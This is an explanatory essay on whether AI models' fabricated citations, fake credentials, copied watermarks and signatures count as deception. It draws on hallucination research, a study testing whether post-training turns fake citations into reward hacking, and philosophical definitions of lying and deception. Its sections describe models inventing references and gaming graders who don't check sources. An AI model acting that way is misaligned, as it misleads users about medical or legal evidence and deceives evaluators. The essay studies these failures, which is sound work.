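# False citations, credentials, signatures and watermarks in AI output, and whether they are deception

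## What are marks of authority and origin, and what do they tell a reader?

The text and pictures that generative AI models produce often carry *marks*, which here means any signs of who made something, checked it or vouches for it. A chatbot's medical answer may end with a reference to a journal article, and a generated photograph may have a picture agency's name across it. Sometimes the article does not exist, or the agency never saw the photograph. A *false mark* implies an origin or endorsement that does not exist, whether the model invented the mark or copied it from somewhere else.

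People disagree about whether a model that produces a false mark deceives its reader. They disagree partly about facts, such as what goes on inside the model and what readers come to believe, and partly about what "deception" means. Intent-based definitions require an aim to mislead, while effect-based definitions require only that the output produce false beliefs.

### The kinds of mark

The most familiar kind is the citation. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes citations in science as verifiable links, so a reader who doubts a claim can follow the reference to the evidence. Lawyers use them similarly, to tie an argument to an earlier judgment. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a made-up case to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, according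 to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

Three hypothetical cases illustrate signatures, seals and credentials. A chatbot might draft a job reference and sign it with the name of a head teacher who has never read it. An image model asked for a picture of a vaccination certificate might draw a health ministry's seal in the corner. A chatbot on a wellness app might introduce itself as a clinical psychologist and give a seven-digit licence number when the user asks.

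Watermarks need no invention. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, sometimes returned pictures with a distorted copy of the Getty Images watermark across them. One user who got it had asked only for a photo of two girls hugging. (Some watermarks have a different job: developers add them to AI output so that people can tell where it came from. These are *provenance marks*, and they include visible labels, hidden statistical patterns and signed metadata.)

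All of these marks let a reader rely on a process that the reader did not see. A patient who has not seen a psychologist's exams takes the licence number as evidence that the psychologist passed them. A reader who sees a citation assumes that a researcher did a study, that a journal accepted it, and that whoever cites it has at least looked at it. These assumptions are reasonable only as long as the mark is hard to produce without the process. Research on online communication calls such marks "honest signals", which *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) explains as signals that are difficult to manipulate or burdensome to produce. Its examples are a verified account on X and the disclosure of a stigmatising illness, which few people would make up because the disclosure would harm them socially.

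Generative models weaken signals like these. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which realistic content and identity documents that used to require a graphic designer or a video editor can now be made with a prompt.

False citations have always been easy to type, but readers had some protection because a believable one took knowledge of the field, such as which journals publish on drug interactions, who works on them, and how the titles usually run. People with that knowledge had mostly gained it by reading the papers, and they could look up a real one with less risk to their reputation. A language model has learned the form of a citation from a huge number of examples and can produce one with almost no effort, whether or not a study lies behind it.

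Marks also differ in how easily a reader can check them. A reference or a licence number points to a public record, which may take a minute to search. A picture of a signature usually gives the reader no record to look up. Easy checking partly makes up for marks having become easier to produce, but only for readers who check, and much of a mark's usefulness is that readers don't have to.

### The grapefruit example

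A user who takes a prescription medicine asks a chatbot whether it is safe with grapefruit juice, and wants a source. The chatbot answers that a glass now and then is fine and cites a paper, with journal, author, title, year and page numbers. The paper does not exist, though the journal is real and a specialist would find the author's surname plausible.

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. It differs from a citation that gives the wrong year for a real paper, a small mistake that a reader can correct. It also differs from an *unsupportive citation*, which refers to a real paper that does not support the claim.

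Even if the advice about the juice is correct, the user will falsely believe that this paper exists and that the advice is based on it. A user who would have checked unsourced advice with a pharmacist may not check this advice.

The example is typical. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four large language models (LLMs), inspected the bad references by hand and found several recurring patterns. In "venue laundering", a real journal or conference is paired with a title it never published. "Author bricolage" combines surnames from the right field into a team that never wrote together. In "title drift", the title closely paraphrases a real one, so it seems familiar. Each part of the reference looks right on its own, but the combination is wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier check by Walters and Wilder of 636 references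 from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which often found real authors attached to fictitious titles.

### How models produce text and images

A language model generates text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

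In the grapefruit case, suppose the answer has reached the words "according to a study in". A journal name is now very likely, and a pharmacology journal is likelier than an astronomy one. After the journal comes an author, and surnames that often occur near "grapefruit" and "interaction" score well. The title follows in the same manner. If the training text mentioned a particular paper often enough, the likeliest continuation may well be that paper's true reference. If it did not, the procedure still yields a continuation, and the result has the same shape. Nothing in the procedure looks the paper up. (Whether the model nonetheless carries some internal information about which of its references are real is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

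The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually forms internal representations of the patterns in them. This produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on what such text usually looks like. Developers then use *post-training* to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer and for correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Either stage could therefore contribute to a fabricated citation, pre-training by teaching the model to continue text in its usual form and post-training by rewarding answers that look complete.

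Many current models also write intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the grapefruit question, it might contain a plan to find a source or a remark that the model can't recall one, so it may provide evidence about how a false reference arose.

A finished AI product usually contains more than the model. With *retrieval*, the system searches the web or a database and adds the results to the model's input, so that the model can copy a reference instead of composing one. This helps, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results. If the Guardian's understanding is right, the prosecutor's imaginary case also came from a search.

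Image models also learn recurring features. The early layers of a network that processes images may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. To make a picture, a model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step towards an image that fits the user's description. If the same grey watermark appears on many unrelated training photographs, the model can learn it as part of how photographs look, because it has no built-in distinction between things in the scene and things printed on top of it.

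### Five situations

A doctor's name with a licence number under it can be harmless in one output and serious in another, depending on where the mark came from and what each party knows about it.

| Situation | A version with grapefruit juice | Is the model's own honesty in question? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented mark | The model cites a paper that nobody wrote | Yes |
| Copied mark | The model closes its answer with a real hospital pharmacy's sign-off, carried over from training text | Yes |
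| Real mark on the wrong content | The model gives a genuine article identifier that leads to a paper on another subject | Yes |
| Mark in fiction or a template | The user wants a scene in which a fictional doctor quotes a study | No, as long as both sides know it is pretend |
| Mark ordered to fool a third party | The user wants a forged pharmacist's letter to show an employer | Not towards the user, who knows the letter is false |

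A "yes" in the table means that the question arises. It does not mean that the model was dishonest.

One reference can fall under more than one heading. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same team's earlier audit of papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research. The audit flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in which an invented title and authors came with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A reader who clicks the identifier and sees a real page may stop there. Unsupportive citations belong under the same heading and are probably even harder to catch, because the title matches too and the reader has to open the paper to find that it concerns a different medicine.

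Copied marks involve the agency or hospital whose name appears on work it never saw, as well as the reader. A model makes a claim when it writes a sentence that names a source, but it is less clear that it does so when it puts a smudged logo in the corner of an image.

The case for excusing fiction rests on a distinction in the constitution that Anthropic published to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view, as in role-play or a persuasive essay written on request. The constitution applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions. That seems right for a short story but less convincing for a template. Suppose a user asks for a sample clinic letter and the model fills in a realistic licence number without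 saying that it is a placeholder. If the user takes the number for a real one, the pretence is no longer shared, and the case belongs in the first row.

The forged letter is a different sort of wrong, because it is the user who deceives someone, using a letter the model wrote. Anthropic's constitution therefore treats such requests under harm avoidance and applies its honesty principles only to the model's own assertions. This distinction is less clear when the model works as an agent and emails the letter to the employer itself. Under the constitution, Claude should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which would seem to include the employer.

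### Lying, misleading, error and deception

The words "error," "lie" and "mislead" overlap in everyday speech, and they are easiest to distinguish by imagining a human pharmacist in the chatbot's place. If she misremembers which paper said what and believes her false statement, she has made an error. If she cites a paper she knows doesn't exist so that the customer will trust her, she has lied. If she cites a real paper on a different medicine, says nothing false about it, and lets the customer assume it covers his, she has misled him without lying.

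People can also mislead by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis.

"Deceive" is the loosest of these words. Its dictionary meaning is to cause someone to believe what is false, so a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Many philosophers find this too broad and use "deceive" only for intentional cases, and "mislead" for both intentional and accidental ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the intentional sense as standard in philosophy and counts jokes, fiction, role play and mere error among the ways to utter a falsehood without lying.

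Lying, as philosophers traditionally define it, requires a statement, but deception does not, and this difference matters for marks. A woman who puts on a police uniform without being an officer has stated nothing, so by that definition she has not lied, though she may well deceive people. People can also deceive by telling the truth, as in the encyclopedia's example of an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will expect a physician. Seals and watermarks resemble the uniform, while a citation is closer to a statement, since whoever gives one is normally claiming that the paper exists.

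All these distinctions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI systems have no intent to deceive, so their fabrications differ in kind from human misinformation. The argument rests partly on the fact that models produce language by predicting the next likely word. This describes how the text is produced, but it does not by itself show that nothing inside the model functions as a belief about a paper it cites. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense.

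Another pharmacist gives a plausible reference without knowing or caring whether it exists. She isn't quite lying, because she doesn't believe the reference is fake, but few customers would call her honest. From the outside, the grapefruit citation looks more like hers than like any of the other pharmacists' citations.

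## Why do models give references that do not exist?

Researchers explain fabricated citations in two ways. The recall explanation is that the model can't reproduce the right reference and generates a plausible one instead. The reward explanation is that training has favoured answers that look sourced, whether or not the source is real.

Both explanations could be true, but the remedies differ. Better memory or search would help with failed recall but wouldn't by itself change what training rewards. A habit that persists because it satisfies people who don't check is also closer to what most people mean by deception than a lapse of memory is.

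### What a model can recall

How well a model recalls a reference depends heavily on how often the reference appeared in its training text. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 recommended computer science papers, and its references were more accurate for papers with more citations. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. Both this paper and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) use citation count as a stand-in for repetition in the training text.

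The instructions in the GPT-4.1 test called for structured output only, so the model had no way to answer "I don't know". The test therefore shows which references the model could recall, but not why a model that is free to decline gives a false reference anyway.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why falsehoods fill the gaps even if the training text contains no errors at all. Their argument compares writing with a yes-or-no test. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so one can use it as a classifier: call a text valid if its probability is above a certain cut-off, and an error if it is below. They prove that a base model writes errors at a rate of at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier makes mistakes. (The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are about right on average, which pre-training encourages.)

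The classifier does well where the right answer follows a pattern, as in spelling, but badly with arbitrary facts. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a stranger's birthday from the other 364 days, a model that names a date will nearly always be wrong.

A reference's format follows a pattern, but no pattern determines whether a particular team published a particular title on particular pages in 2014. This would explain why fabricated citations are so well formed.

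Kalai and colleagues also give a way to estimate how often a base model will get arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample. Many papers are cited only a few times, so their references are probably more like a stranger's birthday, which rarely appears in the training text, than Einstein's, which appears often.

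None of this forces a finished assistant to fabricate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger result, Xu and colleagues' proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Failed recall explains why the model has no true reference to give, so something else must explain why it gives a reference anyway.

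### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests work like a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that the model's best candidate for the grapefruit reference has a 5% chance of being right, and that a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. The expected scores are:

- guess: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05
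- abstain: 0

If wrong answers lose no points, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Even with the 1-point penalty, the grapefruit guess would have an expected score of −0.90.

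Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, gives an example from a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

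Models also seem to keep guessing when they no longer have an incentive to. Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how each question would be scored. At the thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering.

The exam argument fits dates better than citations. A randomly guessed birthday is right one time in 365, but an invented title with invented authors and page numbers is almost never right, so it scores well only if the grader doesn't check. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to any answer with a source, but looks up one source in twenty and gives 0 if it doesn't exist. A fabricated citation then scores 0.95 points on average, while an honest "I can't recall a source" scores 0.

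Post-training can encourage a model to invent references. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model inherits this bias, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. This would be *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a training measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

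In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compares this behaviour to a student's guessing. As a schoolboy he guessed on multiple-choice tests, but he never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every inventor he couldn't name, although it would occasionally have been right. He imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but hands in an essay anyway, citing an invented book by an invented historian. The essay has a tiny chance of being right, which is better than none. Human students mostly don't do this because it would be embarrassing. He argues that models guess because their training taught them to and they have no shame to stop them.

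Alexander had planned to call these outputs lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model is giving its best guess, not holding back a better answer. He still thinks the model knows that the guess is probably wrong. That claim needs evidence about what goes on inside the model, which the exam analogy can't provide.

Alexander's account of training is also too simple. He writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. That is true of most benchmarks, but pre-training scores the model on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so it does penalize misplaced confidence. Pre-training teaches the model to spread probability sensibly across possible continuations, and a single confident reference appears when the software picks one of them. Alexander adds that companies then use post-training to reduce hallucination, but there is evidence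 that post-training increases hallucinated citations, at least in smaller models.

### Testing the reward explanation

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, set out to separate failed recall from reward, and registered the hypotheses and the statistical analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions, divided equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Within each field there were 100 questions of each of three types:

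- *Well-known*: the work exists and many others cite it. Half of the academic papers in this group had more than 9,999 citations.
- *Obscure but real*: the work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so the model has probably not memorised it.
- *Unanswerable*: no such work exists, so any citation offered as the answer is false. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any question that came close to a real work.

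The argument depends on the questions about obscure works. A model is unlikely to recall the right reference for an obscure work, and it can't recall one for a work that doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if failed recall fully explained the false references, models should behave similarly on both types of question. If training had rewarded fabrication, they should behave differently. The registered prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

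The models were twelve checkpoints, or versions saved at different points in training. They came from three families with openly available weights: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu 3 families start from Meta's Llama 3.1. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a version after preference optimisation, which uses raters' preferences, and the released model. The released Tülu 3 models also had reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Because the checkpoints in each family share a base model, differences between them come from post-training, not different designs.

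Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone. Another added a request for at least two academic citations in standard format. A third asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. The fourth told the model it could say it was unsure. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any false citation, and as not fabricated if it contained no citations. Citations were checked using databases and an AI judge with web search. These checks had enough errors that the differences between groups are more reliable than the absolute rates.

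### What happens when the user asks for sources

Asking for citations had opposite effects on the base models and the post-trained ones. The table gives Naboulsi's estimates of the share of answers with a fabricated citation, for the original twelve checkpoints and for a later analysis of fifteen.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 original base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
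| 9 original post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base models, later analysis | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained models, later analysis | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

In the original group, the two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the gap is above 40 points in each of the three fields. Failed recall alone can't explain the rise, because the prompt changed while the model stayed the same.

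Base models often ignore the request for citations and rarely cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the released version. The low base-model figures therefore don't show honesty, because an answer without citations can't contain a false one.

A more mundane explanation of the rise is that people who ask for citations may get longer answers, which have more room for false references. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs tests this. Post-trained models fabricated references in about 45% of their answers to it, against 74% when the prompt asked for citations, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 12.6 points under the procedure Naboulsi first registered, which counted a reference as real if it had a database match. A hand check found that some of those matches were false, so the corrected procedure rechecked many of them. The result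 is more convincing because an earlier trial on one commercial model had pointed the other way, and Naboulsi had committed in advance to counting a gap of 5 points or more in that direction as evidence against the hypothesis.

Models also give more citations when asked for them, which creates more chances for a false one. In the fifteen-model analysis, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The number of citations therefore explains much of the difference. Naboulsi warns against treating the rest as a pure tendency to invent, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

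The later analysis added three checkpoints: another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The rise among post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall among base models almost disappeared because of the Qwen base model. Its raw fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as in a post-trained model, while the rate fell in the other three base models. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen differs. Its developer may have included assistant-style exchanges in the pre-training text, but the study didn't test that. Developers choose which models to label "base", and the label doesn't guarantee that a model has learned only to continue ordinary text.

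### What happens over the course of training

The registered prediction of an extra rise in fabrication for obscure works failed. Fabrication for these works rose from 4.8% of answers in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones, but it also rose steeply for the well-known and unanswerable questions. The study was planned for 23 checkpoints but used twelve, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed a real effect. The fifteen-model analysis raised that chance to 83% and again found no extra rise for obscure works, with an estimate slightly in the opposite direction.

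This counts against the specific prediction more than against the reward explanation. A grader who never checks references can't tell an obscure paper from an imaginary one, so rewarding answers for looking sourced could increase fabrication generally, which is roughly what happened. Naboulsi notes that the result is consistent with a general disposition but doesn't treat that as evidence for one.

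Models still fabricate less about works they are more likely to recall. When the prompt contained only the question, they fabricated in 16% of answers about well-known works, 29% about obscure ones and 55% about works that don't exist (raw rates, pooled across all twelve checkpoints). When the prompt also asked for citations, the rates were 45%, 51% and 61%. The request raised fabrication most for well-known works, perhaps because it asked for at least two references and a model that knows one famous paper may not know a second. It seems that recall affects whether a reference is true, while post-training and the prompt largely determine whether the model offers one.

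The timing of the increase is awkward for the idea that preference rewards cause fabrication. These are the raw rates at each stage, over all four prompts:

| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model imitates examples and no rater scores its answers. If the examples cite papers that the model can't recall, it may learn to make up references. Preference optimisation then added another 12 to 16 points, so reward may explain part of the rise. But the models also gave more citations per answer after this stage, and the final stage added almost nothing.

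Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would prefer the answers that post-trained models give. The grader was a simple scorer that used only the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether their authors and journals looked plausible. It had no information about whether the works existed. The scorer was trained on Tülu 3 answers and then compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the released model. It scored the released model's answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

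Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure fell to 52%, and almost all of those pairs were ties. The scorer favoured the model that cited more, which also fabricated more, but not because its fake references were convincing. This makes the reward explanation plausible, since a grader can easily count sources. It isn't evidence that the reward models behind Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 favoured answers with more citations.

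### Reward or obedience?

Naboulsi's own answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. When a user asks for two references, a model that can't look anything up writes two anyway, because it has learned to do as users ask. This explanation doesn't require a flaw in the reward. It also accounts for the base models, which mostly ignore the request, and for the jump after supervised fine-tuning, where models first learn to follow instructions. The three-paragraph prompt can't rule it out, because following a request for length doesn't involve adding citations.

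The two accounts overlap somewhat, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. An invented reference follows the instruction only on the surface, since the user wanted papers that exist, and a grader who checked would count it as a failure to comply. But rewarding citations as such and training a model to be generally obedient are different causes, and developers would need to change different things to address them.

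It is unknown how far any of this applies to frontier models. The study's models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters and worked without search. A planned comparison with commercial models never took place, and it could not have repeated the main test, because companies don't offer the base versions of those models through their services. Frontier models may also be much more likely to state that they have no source.

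As Naboulsi says, separating the effect of reward from that of obedience would require changing the reward during training. Several copies of a single fine-tuned checkpoint could get the same further training, except for how citations are treated. One copy would earn reward for every citation, with nobody checking. Another would earn nothing for citations but keep the same reward for following instructions. If the copy rewarded for citations then fabricated much more on request, the reward would be responsible for the difference. If both fabricated equally often, obedience and poor recall would be enough to explain it. A copy that lost points for every false reference would show whether training can remove the habit, but not where it came from.

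## Is a false mark deception if deception requires intent?

Philosophers who define deception by intent usually start from the traditional definition, which James Mahon gives in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore still a lie, but it isn't deception. If a pharmacist gives a customer a fake reference and he sees through it, she has lied to him but hasn't deceived him.

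In the grapefruit case, the user ends up with a false belief about the source. It is harder to say what the model believed or whether it intended anything.

### What the deceiver has to believe

The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a looser definition, on which the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a case from Bas van Fraassen. Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it happens to be dangerous. He has deceived her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one, which would require him to believe that the bridge was unsafe. Mahon doesn't think the example is a compelling reason to give up the traditional definition.

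A model that writes a reference with no information about whether the paper exists is in much the same position as Michael. The table gives the verdicts for any human or machine whose false reference convinces a reader.

| State of whoever gives the reference | Traditional definition | Carson's looser definition |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the paper doesn't exist, and wants the reader to believe it does | Deception | Deception |
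| Has no belief about the paper, and wants the reader to believe it exists | Not deception | Deception |
| Has no belief about the paper, and no aim concerning the reader's beliefs | Not deception | Not deception |
| Believes the paper exists | Not deception | Not deception |

Some philosophers add that the deceiver must produce the misleading evidence. On this view, if Andrew gets Ben to read somebody else's book about vampires in England, and Ben comes to believe in them, Andrew hasn't deceived him. He would have if he had written the book himself. A model that fabricates a citation produces the misleading evidence itself. A chatbot that copies a fake reference from a web page is more like Andrew handing over somebody else's book, although the user ends up with the same false belief.

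### A test based on behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turn Carson's looser definition into conditions that refer only to behaviour, so that nobody has to settle whether AI systems have minds. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
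3. S does not believe the proposition.

They define belief and intention by what an agent would have done in other circumstances. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place.

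Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, and attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for taking the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong.

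All three conditions hold. The opponent has a false belief. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the proposition "I am strong", and by the definition it doesn't believe that proposition. It defends in order to prevent an attack, since a weak signaller could retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent were never going to attack.

In the grapefruit case, the proposition is "this paper exists". The user believes it in the required sense if he skips the pharmacist because of the reference and would have gone had he known it was fake. Suppose the model would have given the same reference even with a database record in its input showing that no such paper exists. Then its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the paper exists, so the model doesn't believe the paper exists. An indifferent guesser can therefore meet the third condition without knowing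 that the reference is false.

But some models that guess a reference would drop it if the database found nothing. By this definition, such a model believed that the paper existed, because it acted as though it did and would have acted differently had it known otherwise. Its false reference was then an honest mistake, like that of the tennis umpire in another of the paper's examples, who sees the ball with 99% accuracy and wrongly calls it in. It seems odd to say that a model believes in a paper it has just made up, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

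Whether the indifferent guesser deceives depends on the first condition. If the model would leave out the reference for a user who will follow the advice with or without a source, it was giving the reference to influence the user. If it would still include the reference, because answers of this kind usually have one or the prompt asked for one, the influence was a side effect.

The timing of the choice also matters. In these games, an agent's policy is whatever maximises its expected score. If training counts as choosing the policy, and raters gave high scores because they took fake references for real ones, misleading the raters is part of the reason the model behaves as it does. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which also defines deception in structural causal games, includes experiments with language models whose goal is to be evaluated as truthful. A model with that goal has a reason to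 mislead any evaluator who doesn't check. But the finished model may have no aim towards a user who gives it no score, since it may only be repeating a habit that earned high scores in training.

### Is it bullshit?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in fellow philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, rather than lies or mistakes. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts or his own beliefs, but does try to deceive people about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

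Someone who cites a source implies that they looked it up or remember reading it. A model that generates a plausible reference without doing either gives a false impression of how it reached its answer, even if the paper turns out to exist.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarises Hicks, Humphries and Slater's distinction between soft and hard bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intent to mislead people about the speaker's relation to the truth. The three are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and think it may produce hard bullshit. Soft bullshit isn't deception on an intent-based definition, because a speaker can be indifferent to the truth without intending to mislead anyone. If the grapefruit citation is only soft bullshit, it isn't deception on that definition.

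Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, objects that the charge is too general. Models can issue factual claims without first assessing whether they are true, but with suitable guardrails they don't have to, so whether the charge holds depends on how a particular model works. This seems right. In the comparison by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini often declined to answer where o4-mini guessed, and it would be strange to call both equally indifferent to truth. On Fisher's view, it also matters whether a model has internal information about which references are real, because failing to use that information is different from lacking it.

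Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging the quality of what models produce instead of looking for the attitudes Frankfurt describes. That would be easier to apply, but it leaves the question of intent unanswered.

### Is a model's answer testimony?

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also questions whether Frankfurt's moral category applies to a language model at all, since indifference to truth is a fault only in something that could have cared about it. Similar reasoning supports the view that a model's text isn't testimony, which normally comes from a speaker who stands behind it. On Carson's account of lying, which the encyclopedia also discusses, a liar invites others to rely on a statement by guaranteeing its truth, and then betrays their trust. A model has no reputation or licence to lose, so it is hard to see what its guarantee would consist of. If there is no guarantee, the grapefruit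 reference can't break one, and the user was mistaken to treat it like a pharmacist's word.

This may show that models can't lie, but it doesn't show that they can't deceive. The woman in the police uniform deceives without lying, and a model could use a reference in the same way if something in it plays the role of her intention.

The view also leaves out the company behind the chatbot. If the company advertises it as a source of reliable medical answers, the company has given its own guarantee, and users who rely on the answers aren't simply confused about what they are reading.

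### Definitions made for machines

Other philosophers adjust the definition so that it can apply to systems without human minds. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) sets a low minimum, under which a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then grades how systems that meet this minimum deceive on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness.

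Thormann explains in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that, for Dung, a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The goal doesn't need to play a direct part in how the system selects its actions.

Fabricated citations would meet this minimum if models give them because readers who believe them reward the model in some way, but not if models give them only because they have learned to supply whatever users request. Naboulsi's experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations. A model that met the minimum could still show high skill, because its references look right to specialists, but low explicitness, if nothing inside it represents what the reader will believe.

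Thormann's main objection is that such a low minimum counts ordinary errors as deception. Suppose forum posts have led a model to represent it as true that a seahorse emoji exists, when there isn't one. A user asks whether it exists, and the model says yes and links to one of the posts. If the model has the goal of satisfying users, the user's false belief serves that goal, and the case meets Dung's minimum. Yet the model has answered in line with its own information. Thormann acknowledges that the objection is limited, because Dung was defining a capacity for deception and agrees that beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs. Still, the objection suggests that the minimum can't settle whether a particular false reference was deceptive.

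Thormann prefers to require beliefs and desires, but in a reduced form. A "g-belief" and a "g-desire" (the *g* is for "generalised") are states whose function is to jointly cause behaviour that tends to bring about the desired thing if the believed thing is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. By this definition, a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, though only about temperature, while a table has none because it can't adjust what it does.

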